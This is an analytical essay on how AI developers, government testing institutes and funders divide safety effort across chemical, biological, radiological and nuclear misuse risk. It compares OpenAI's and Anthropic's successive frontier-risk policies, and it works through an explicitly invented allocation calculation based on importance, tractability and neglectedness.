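# Allocating AI safety and policy effort across nuclear, biological and chemical risk

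## What CBRN covers and who decides where effort goes

Governments have long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the acronym CBRN because each can threaten many people at once. Capable AI systems raise a new worry. By explaining science and helping to plan and troubleshoot a project, they might help someone obtain or use such a weapon who would otherwise have failed. AI developers, the government institutes that test their systems, and the funders of research and defences all spend money on reducing this risk. Each has to decide where its next specialist or million dollars should go, for example whether to hire a virologist or a nuclear engineer.

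The acronym is a poor guide to where effort should go, because the four weapons differ in what stops an attacker today, whether the harm spreads by itself after release, and who is likely to try. Some writers add explosives and write CBRNE, and TIME describes the leading AI companies' public commitments as covering that longer list. All the cases involve misuse. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the key feature of CBRN risk is a malicious person who carries out an attack more effectively with AI's help. That person may work for a state or independently, and Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to help both kinds of actor.

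### The four weapon types

A chemical weapon is a chemical used to kill or injure deliberately through its toxic properties. Intent is central to the definition used by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the treaty covers every toxic chemical and precursor unless it is held for a permitted purpose and in a quantity consistent with that purpose. Many of these substances have ordinary civilian uses, so governments cannot restrict access to all of them, and a good part of the barrier to an attack has to come from the skill needed for production and delivery. A chemical does not multiply after release, so the harm is roughly proportional to the amount the attacker prepared. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists state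 programmes, terrorist and criminal groups, and lone individuals as potential users.

UNODA's *Biological weapons*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, defines these weapons as ones that spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. Across the four CBRN categories, only contagious biological agents can cause harm that grows and crosses borders with no further work from the attacker, because they pass from person to person. Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, behave much more like chemicals, and the treaties count them as both chemical and biological weapons. Materials are easier to obtain than they are for nuclear weapons, since pathogens occur in nature and companies make DNA to order. Much of the remaining barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions convey badly. UNODA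 is concerned about states, but adds that recent technology could make individuals or terrorist groups more likely to acquire biological weapons. It also warns that investigators would struggle to tell an attack from a natural outbreak, so an attacker might hope never to be identified.

Chemistry and biology come up first in most discussions of AI misuse because skill is a barrier to making these weapons, and an AI tutor could plausibly lower it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, states that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers" for both weapon types. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also finds that the effect on real-world risk remains substantially uncertain, because making such weapons still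 involves practical obstacles.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The familiar version is the dirty bomb, a conventional explosive packed with such material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it a weapon of "mass disruption". According to its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and the explosive itself would cause more injury than the radiation. The lasting damage would be fear, contaminated property and an expensive clean-up. Unlike a contagious disease, radioactive material becomes less harmful as it spreads.

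Getting hold of radioactive material is the hardest part of a dirty bomb attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs*, and small groups are the usual concern. Accounts differ on how hard the material is to get. Hospitals, laboratories and construction sites all use radioactive sources, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2016) rates radiological terrorism as far more likely than nuclear terrorism because the material is abundant and often badly secured. The NRC describes its own security programme as effective and says the vast majority of the materials under its more than 22,000 licences would be useless in a dirty bomb. Both can be right, since the NRC is judging its own work in one country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive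 material was outside regulatory control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). That total includes unauthorised disposal as well as smuggling, and 730 of the incidents were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

The radiological category also includes events much more severe than a dirty bomb. Sabotage could turn a nuclear power plant into a radiological weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) cites the 1986 Chernobyl accident, whose radiation effects are still significant nearly 40 years later. A planner who rates all radiological risk as low severity is considering dirty bombs but overlooking power plants.

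Nuclear weapons release energy through fission or fusion, in an explosion that the NRC says is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's. States are the usual concern, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in *Risk Analysis*, counts only nine that have the weapons. Case Lackner and Kara think a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but they do not rule out a crude device. Enough information for a crude device is already public, so they think the main bottleneck is the nuclear material, most of which is kept in fortified buildings under armed guard.

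The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, comes to the same view in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The paper contrasts nuclear work with biology and chemistry, where evaluators can more easily identify knowledge that is dangerous in itself. It argues that if material is the bottleneck, it may make more sense to test and strengthen the defences of nuclear sites than to concentrate on what AI models can do. This inference is reasonable, but the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Both papers grew out of the same 2025 workshop series, which the Forum paid for, and the Forum's member companies would have less to do if the main task fell to the people who guard reactors. The Forum also concedes that developers can hardly design a realistic nuclear test, or say what result should alarm them, when governments classify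 the relevant threats and weaknesses.

AI in nuclear command is a separate danger. The fear is that software could cause or hasten a launch by a state that already has nuclear weapons. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a separate principle for it. Work on it competes for the same nuclear funding.

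### The terms of the choice

Marginal uplift is what an AI system lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A model that repeats published instructions adds little, but one that works out why an attempt failed and explains how to fix it can add a lot. An alarming answer from a model is therefore weak evidence of uplift until someone checks what a search engine would have given. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in its definition, which compares the model's help with "standard internet search, open literature, community forums".

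AI-attributable risk, which follows from uplift, is the part of the expected harm from a weapon type that exists only because AI is available. It can be small even for a terrible weapon if AI does little to help the attacker. Changes to an AI model can reduce only this part of the risk, because the rest existed before the model and would remain if the developer switched it off.

A safeguard is a measure an AI developer takes to prevent misuse while allowing ordinary use. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, running a classifier (a second program that screens questions and answers), vetting the accounts that get fuller access, and protecting the model's weights (the files needed to run it) from theft.

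Existing controls are the barriers outside the AI system. A pharmacist, for example, asks for a prescription whether the customer learned the drug's name from a doctor, a book or a chatbot. Nuclear material is kept under guard, and controls on chemicals include treaty inspection and export licensing. Biology has a weaker control, the screening of DNA orders, which the research group Convergence Analysis (2024) said should urgently become mandatory. A strong control makes an AI safeguard on the same route less valuable, because a person whom the model helps still has to get past the control.

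Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives. The first lifeguard on an unwatched beach may save several people a year, while a tenth changes almost nothing. Case Lackner and Kara report that people in AI have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, which by this test is a reason to favor the nuclear engineer. But a problem can also receive little effort because there is little risk to reduce, as on a beach where nobody swims. Guards already protect most weapons-usable material, and a subject can be neglected within AI while armies and regulators spend heavily on it. Neglectedness therefore needs to be considered together with tractability, which is how much a given amount of effort reduces a risk. Combining these quantities into a single estimate requires arithmetic and some contested judgments about the worst outcomes.

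### What each decision-maker can move

Developers control the model, so they choose which evaluations to run, which safeguards to build, how to categorise the weapon types, and where to set a capability threshold (the level of ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards). *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies may be the first to recognise a new capability, but that experts on weapons and conflict are needed to judge whether it creates a concrete security risk. That is one argument for making the next hire such an expert rather than another machine-learning engineer.

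Amazon's study (Gupta et al.) shows a developer using each of the tools available to it in turn. The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans across the four weapon types. Some used ordinary internet search, some used an unreleased AI model, and some drafted plans with internet search and then revised them with the model. Specialists scored the plans without knowing how each had been produced. The model's help exceeded the threshold the team had set in advance only in the radiological domain. The company then added training data to address the weaknesses it had found, updated its content filter, and reported that a repeat test fell below the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the company was examining its own product, so the result is better evidence of how a developer can act than of how dangerous the radiological route is.

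The study divided its own staffing almost evenly, with 12 technical experts for chemistry, 12 for biology, and 11 each for the radiological and nuclear domains. An even split makes sense for comparing four domains, but it is much less obvious that a permanent team should copy it. The radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, because the two fields share so much knowledge, and the experts on terrorist operations worked across several domains. One hire can therefore cover more than one weapon type, though this depends on the field. A nuclear engineer can cover some radiological work, while a virologist can cover far less of chemistry.

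Government safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, choose what to test and whom to hire, and they provide independent judgments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that agencies build enough expertise to assess claims about AI capabilities "without relying entirely on private-sector assurances". An institute may also have an advantage where secrecy is the obstacle, since a government can clear its own staff to read material that no company will see. A nuclear specialist could then be more useful at an institute than at a developer. However, an institute does not own the model, so it can find a problem and press for a repair, but the developer has to make it.

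Funders decide which organisations exist and which defences outside AI models get built. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' report and for the workshops behind it, which drew more than 300 people. The AI developers' own industry body funded the Vienna workshops, which brought together nuclear security experts and AI developers who, as Case Lackner and Kara note, had had little contact before. Although a funder cannot retrain a model or read a classified file, it can put its money into DNA screening or the security of hospital radiation sources instead of work on AI models, and those defences also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

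## How AI developers and laws group and rank the four weapon types

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on which catastrophic risks they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Once a policy sets a capability threshold for a weapon type, the company has to keep testing for it, which gives it a continuing reason to fund specialists in that weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both used to set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a whole. Both have since narrowed the thresholds in their main policies to chemical and biological weapons, and both put biology first. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers still name all four types together, and each company has a separate document for meeting such requirements.

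### OpenAI's single category

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most severe risks. The framework had four risk categories, each with four levels: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to act without human direction). For CBRN, a model at the low level was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. At the medium level, it gave meaningfully better help to experts. At the high level, it let someone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat, or let an expert develop a new one. The critical level included a model that let anyone create a known threat, and one that could run the whole process through connected equipment without human involvement. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing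 it only if that risk was high or lower.

OpenAI grouped risks for administrative reasons, citing "operational efficiencies" and the wish for a fairly short list. It did not argue that the four weapons were alike, and its own text already treated them differently. It used an introductory biology course as its example of basic training, and a biological agent that spreads easily and has high mortality as its example of a highly dangerous new threat. It also wrote that giving novices the ability to create a threat would require drastic action "especially for biological and chemical risks", because the materials for those weapons are less demanding. The later split therefore followed a distinction that OpenAI had drawn from the start.

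### The five criteria of version 2

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, broke up the CBRN category. OpenAI now sorts dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and binding consequences, and Research Categories, which it studies but does not yet hold to a threshold. A capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

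- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario would cause harm above a high bar of deaths, injuries or economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools (those of 2021, for example) at the same scale, at the same cost, or with the same kind of attacker.
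- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed its list of criteria. "Net new" is similar to marginal uplift, but its baseline excludes all frontier AI, which usefully prevents a developer from dropping a risk merely because a competitor's model already gives the same help. No criterion covers existing controls directly, so they can only be considered under "plausible". The list also omits neglectedness, which is understandable for a company deciding what to check in its own product but makes the list a poor guide for a funder.

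Unlike the other criteria, "measurable" has nothing to do with the size of the danger, so even an enormous risk fails it if nobody outside government can test for that risk.

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards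 and security controls.

OpenAI made nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category, and it gives several reasons. Basic information on nuclear weapons design is public, but the information and expertise needed to make a working weapon are substantial and classified. An attacker also faces physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion) and specialised equipment. OpenAI also holds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context", because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment.

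OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria nuclear weapons fail. Its argument about classified work seems to be about measurement, while the physical barriers make a successful attack less plausible. Severity is unlikely to be the problem. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, supports this reading because it describes Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". The difference between the two lists therefore partly reflects what a private company can test, so the lists shouldn't be read as a ranking of how dangerous the weapons are.

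The case for moving radiological weapons is much weaker. OpenAI calls them a "related but distinct" risk and says its nuclear work informs its work on them. It expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe, so it gives them priority in its research. But a dirty bomb needs no fissile material or classified design. OpenAI could argue that a dirty bomb would do too little harm to meet its severity criterion. That argument might well succeed, but it does not appear in version 2. Amazon's radiological test also suggests that a company can do at least some work in this area without a security clearance.

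The change of category affects what OpenAI commits to do. For a Tracked Category, it measures capability at each covered release, prepares safeguards in advance, and commits to publishing the scope and results of its testing for major releases. For a Research Category, it develops scenarios of how harm could occur, works on better tests, and shares summaries "where feasible". Its listed response to nuclear and radiological capability is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it states no capability level that would trigger this response. OpenAI still builds safeguards against high-risk weapons queries and checks how well its models refuse them. A nuclear specialist at the company would therefore have research to do, but there would be no nuclear capability threshold that could delay a release.

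### Biological tests for a chemical risk

OpenAI's framework puts biological and chemical threats in one category. According to a footnote, OpenAI will build safeguards against both, but it will prioritise biological tests and use their results as the indicator for the whole category, because biological threats are potentially more severe. This makes the biological tests proxy evaluations, meaning tests in one domain that developers use to judge risk in another.

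Using biological tests as the indicator for chemistry too saves money, and it is sensible in one respect: when a model crosses the High threshold in biology, safeguards for chemistry also come into force, even if its chemistry is unremarkable. The more worrying possibility is that a model could become much better at chemistry while its biology stayed below the threshold, for example because a developer had trained it heavily on industrial chemistry. The indicator would not change. How likely this is depends on how closely the two abilities rise together, and OpenAI's framework offers no evidence on that. OpenAI does have some discretion, since the final decision on a threshold rests on all the available evidence and its internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper investigation.

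One clause in the top threshold, the critical level, also dropped chemical threats. In 2023 the clause covered a model that could complete the full production cycle of any regulated or new CBRN threat. By 2025 it referred only to a biological threat.

### Anthropic's move from CBRN to chemical and biological

Anthropic split the category later than OpenAI and went further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. The company added a threshold for help to states on 31 March 2025, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 of the policy (Anthropic, 2025), from May of that year, had two CBRN thresholds. CBRN-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 protections, which are defences against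 misuse and against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers.

CBRN-4, the threshold added in March, was a model's ability to "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams. The model might do this by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, or sharply lowering technical barriers. Anthropic expected to require a higher level of protection, ASL-4, but had not yet worked out what that would involve. Nuclear expertise was more clearly relevant to this threshold than to any other either company has published, because this one concerned states.

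The threshold lasted less than a year. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and has two weapons thresholds, both covering only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 for short elsewhere, but not in the policy.

CB-1 covers "non-novel" weapons. Like CBRN-3, it refers to a person with a basic technical background, but it also requires that the weapon have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers "novel" weapons, and Anthropic has rewritten it once. Version 3.0 defined it as the ability to significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, obtain and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

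Anthropic revised this wording in version 3.3, in May 2026. To cross the threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, a model must be able to substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it lets that team complete a project that, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, would have required recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The harm must now be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, a lower bar than before. The new version is also closer to a definition of marginal uplift, because it specifies both the help the model gives and the baseline.

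Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Under version 2.2, reaching a threshold triggered required safeguards. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to following the recommendations. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

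Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a nuclear or radiological threshold, and neither explains why. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 mention no change on this point. A separate threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, could still cover nuclear weapons, because Anthropic includes "weapons development" among the relevant fields. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under that threshold, so it does not test for nuclear work there.

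Anthropic gives its reason in a footnote to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February alongside version 3.0. It says it has dropped the term CBRN "for the time being" and now focuses on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more, while radiological and nuclear threats depend more on access to materials. Anthropic adds that it is working closely with the US Department of Energy to make sure it models nuclear weapons risk adequately.

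The written policy changed more than the practice did. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the earlier ASL-3 standard for releasing models as "primarily about risks from chemical and biological weapons", although the threshold that triggered the standard had covered all four weapon types.

### Two different reasons for the same ranking

OpenAI and Anthropic rank the four weapon types almost identically, and both mention materials, but OpenAI relies heavily on secrecy to explain its ranking. If secrecy is the main obstacle, cleared staff and a government partner could remove it, and nuclear capability might in time get its own threshold. OpenAI allows for this by describing its Research Categories as areas that may become Tracked Categories. If the main obstacle is material, better testing would change little, because AI would add little to the nuclear risk unless it began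 to help attackers get past the guards.

Anthropic's reason is the better of the two for deciding where effort should go, because it directly addresses the risk attributable to AI. But it is only one sentence long, and it treats dirty bombs and nuclear warheads as if the same scarcity of materials limited both. Radioactive sources for a dirty bomb are far more widely available than weapons-usable uranium, so the argument is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones. OpenAI's reasoning has the same weakness.

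Anthropic also sets out how it chooses which threats to prioritise. It looks for:

- high potential damage combined with a high likelihood of that damage
- a clear role for AI beyond what other technologies and background conditions already allow
- a scenario that still looks credible next to historical cases
- some further factors, such as whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether the threat would come with little warning

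The main difference from OpenAI's five criteria is that these do not include measurability. The company defends its short list by arguing that concentrating on a few risks produces stronger safeguards and analyses than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that those safeguards often partly carry over to other risks. The same argument for concentrating effort applies to a small safety team, whichever weapons it chooses.

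Within the chemical and biological category, Anthropic prioritises biological threats with pandemic potential. A successful attack could do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are rare, and AI could help with the knowledge and skills that attackers lack. Anthropic thinks chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give the authorities a chance to detect them before then. It developed these views with outside experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

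Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. This criterion is slightly at odds with its ranking, because Anthropic also says that terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties. The catastrophes it cites for biology, such as COVID-19, the 1918 influenza and the Black Death, are pandemics rather than recorded terrorist attacks. Its ranking therefore depends on the claim that AI will change the pattern, which Anthropic acknowledges remains very uncertain.

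Anthropic's choice of tests also favours biology. The report's summary table for the chemical and biological category lists five kinds of evidence: a trial of planning for biological weapons, expert probing on the same subject, two sets of virology tests, and a set of general biology lab tasks. None is a dedicated chemistry test. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not state that it uses biology as a proxy for the whole category, but relying on these tests comes close to doing so.

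The two companies' documents compare as follows.

| Document | How it groups the weapons | Place of nuclear and radiological |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta framework, December 2023 | One CBRN category with four levels | Inside the category |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 | One biological and chemical category with two thresholds; biological tests decide | Research Category with no threshold |
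| Anthropic, policy version 2.2, May 2025 | Two CBRN thresholds, one for people with basic training and one for state programmes | Inside both thresholds |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.0, February 2026 | Two chemical and biological thresholds | No threshold; reason given only in the Risk Report |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4, July 2026 | The same two thresholds, with the one on novel weapons reworded | No threshold; no reason given |

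Other developers may divide the field differently. Amazon's researchers, for example, tested all four weapon types separately. Anthropic says that Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of the original 2023 policy.

### What the laws ask for

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary policies into obligations. According to Anthropic's summary, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. All three group the four weapon types together, which the two companies no longer do in their own thresholds.

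The effect is clearest in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet the California law and the EU code, among others. Its single CBRN category covers the risk of "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". A model might do this by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or by increasing the impact they can achieve. The category extends from the design and acquisition of weapons or materials to their release and use. It is also broader than the one in the Preparedness Framework because it includes accidents and sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. A serious radiological incident could therefore meet this threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

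Persuasion also reappears in the legal document, as nuclear weapons do. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but "harmful manipulation" is one of the legal document's four risk categories. OpenAI explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

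Within the CBRN category, however, OpenAI keeps its old priorities. It says it principally builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats and puts biological tests first, and it repeats the Preparedness Framework's reasons for treating nuclear weapons separately. The category has three tiers of capability, the lowest of which covers models that offer little beyond public information or only minor help to experts. The middle tier refers to known biological or chemical threats, and the top tier's examples of a dangerous threat are all biological. A model that gave serious help with a radiological device would fall within the category by name but would not fit the description of any tier.

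Anthropic similarly keeps statutory definitions of "catastrophic risk", such as California's, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy uses the term in its ordinary sense, and the company addresses the statutory definitions in compliance documents, including its *Frontier Compliance Framework*.

A lawmaker who puts all four weapons in one definition can oblige a developer to address each of them in writing, but the developer still largely chooses which ones to test for and assign staff to. In its legal framework, OpenAI commits to continue researching nuclear and radiological threats and to consult national security officials about them. It had already made much the same commitments voluntarily in April 2025.

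## Calculating where the next unit of effort does most good

OpenAI and Anthropic put biology first, but a ranking doesn't show whether biology should get 60% of a budget or 99%. A short calculation can answer that, given four estimates for each weapon type: how much AI raises the yearly chance of an attack, how many people an attack would kill, how easily work reduces the risk, and how much work is already under way. Nobody has good estimates of all four, but the calculation is still worth doing, mainly because it shows which estimate the decision depends on.

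### Deriving the rule

Each weapon type gets a weight, w, equal to its AI-attributable risk:

w = (rise in the yearly probability of a successful attack due to AI) × (expected deaths from one attack)

The weight is the average number of deaths a year that AI adds. It leaves out fear and clean-up costs, so it understates the harm from radiological attacks in particular.

Write e for the effort that a weapon type receives, in staff or dollars, and t for its tractability. The usual assumption is that returns diminish in a particular way, so that the harm prevented is

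w × t × ln(e)

plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time e doubles, so going from one specialist to two achieves as much as going from ten to twenty. Since ln(2) is about 0.69, each doubling of effort removes a fraction of the risk equal to about 0.69 × t.

The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve. The slope of ln(e) is 1/e, so the next unit is worth

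w × t / e

If this value is higher in biology than in chemistry, moving a unit of effort from chemistry to biology prevents more harm with the same total effort. The planner should keep moving units until the value is the same for every weapon type. Call that common value k. Then w × t / e = k for every weapon type, so e = w × t / k. Effort should therefore be proportional to w × t, and the best share for each weapon type is its own w × t divided by the total for all four. If the assumptions hold, these shares don't depend on the total amount of effort, so a team of ten and a team of a thousand should divide themselves in the same proportions.

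### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many philanthropists already use this formula, which they know as the importance, tractability and neglectedness method. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 for a project that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt then formally defined the three factors, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted his definitions in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Importance is the good done by solving a given fraction of the problem, which corresponds to w. Tractability is the fraction solved by a given percentage increase in resources, which corresponds to t. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one extra person or dollar represents, which is 1/e. Multiplying the three gives w × t / e.

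The match is exact only when returns are logarithmic. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) shows that tractability then stays constant as effort grows. It also points out that a low level of existing effort favors more work only if returns diminish. If each new worker achieves as much as the last, the number already working on the problem makes no difference.

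The condition that the next unit should be worth the same everywhere also guides real grants. Oehlsen (2024) describes it as one of two key frameworks behind Open Philanthropy's giving on global health and wellbeing, alongside the three-factor method. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the organisation now gives significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to judge over the medium term.

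80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, and it is easy to mismatch them when assessing weapons. If w covers only the risk that AI adds, e should cover only work on that risk. The guards at a uranium store already reduce w, so a planner who also included their salaries in e would count the guards against nuclear work twice.

Definitions can also tilt the result, because a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. "Engineered pandemics" will score better than "biological weapons", which includes many toxins and non-contagious agents. Comparing engineered pandemics with all chemical risks would therefore build in a bias towards biology.

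### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented to show how the rule works. Tractability is set to 1 for all four weapon types, and current spending totals 100 units.

| Weapon type | Rise in yearly probability | Deaths | Weight | Best share | Present share | Value of next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.4% | 90% | 11.1 |
| Chemical | 1% | 500 | 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 1.0 |
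| Radiological | 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 | 0.02% | 1% | 0.25 |
| Nuclear | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.25 |

Biology should get about 99% of the budget, even though AI raises the chance of a chemical attack ten times as much as it raises the chance of a biological one. Biology already gets 90%, but the next unit of effort should still go there because it would do 11 times as much good as in chemistry.

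If a biological attack would kill 10,000 people instead of a million, the weight for biology falls from 1,000 to 10, and the best shares become about 62% for biology, 31% for chemistry, 2% for radiological weapons and 6% for nuclear. Biology should still get the most money, but the next unit should go to chemistry, where it is worth 1.0, compared with only 0.11 in biology. Whether the next hire should be a biologist depends on how many biologists the team already has as well as on the size of the risk, though people often assume it follows from biology being the biggest risk.

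At the present spending levels in the table, the next unit of effort goes to biology unless the expected death toll from a biological attack is below 90,000. A planner therefore doesn't need to know whether the toll is 400,000 or 4 million.

Both results in the example are close calls by 80,000 Hours' standard. Biology comes out ahead by a factor of 11 under the first figures, and chemistry by a factor of 9 under the second. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so each gap is about two points. It treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call, and is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only if they differ by four points, a factor of 100.

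Tractability could reverse either result. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that most problems people seriously consider are within a factor of ten, in either direction, of the tractability of a baseline problem where doubling the resources solves 10%. If work on chemistry were 12 times as tractable as work on biology, the next unit of effort would go to chemistry even under the first figures. Tractability also depends on who does the work, since secrecy hampers a company's nuclear research more than a government institute's.

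### Start-up costs and shared safeguards

The logarithm is a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt derives it by imagining a field of many separate problems, where about as many cost between $1 million and $10 million to solve as between $10 million and $100 million. A problem's cost is unrelated to its benefit, and people solve the cheapest problems first, so each doubling of total resources yields roughly the same benefit. He finds some support in the history of science, where the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that major discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially.

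But Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start and end of a field, and AI misuse is a young field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but returns closer to a square root in new ones. He is unsure how well the study measured progress, because it counted leading researchers. If the square root of e replaces ln(e), the best share is proportional to the square of w × t, which favors concentrating effort. Under the second set of figures, biology's share would rise from 62% to 79%, and the next unit in chemistry would be worth about twice as much as in biology instead of nine times as much.

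The logarithm also makes the first sliver of effort in any domain infinitely valuable, which is the only reason every weapon type in the example gets some money. Using ln(1 + e) instead fixes this. With a budget of 100 units and the first set of figures, the revised formula gives everything to biology, because even the first unit in chemistry (worth 5) does less good than the hundredth in biology (worth about 10). The half a percent for chemistry in the table is therefore not a reason to cover chemistry.

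Real projects often have the opposite problem, since the first units of effort may achieve nothing. In the discussion under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, a reader gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the disease emerged, but going from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced one and delivered it to billions of people. Another reader looked into funding adaptation to extreme heat and could not find any organisations to give money to. Nuclear evaluation at an AI company looks similar. It needs people with security clearances and somewhere for them to work before it can produce a useful result, and a tenth of a percent of the budget would not pay for either.

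Staff also have to be assigned in whole numbers. In a team of 16, the best shares under the second set of figures come to about one nuclear specialist and a quarter of a radiological one. The planner can avoid the fraction by combining the two roles, since Amazon found when recruiting experts for its study that the two fields draw largely on the same people.

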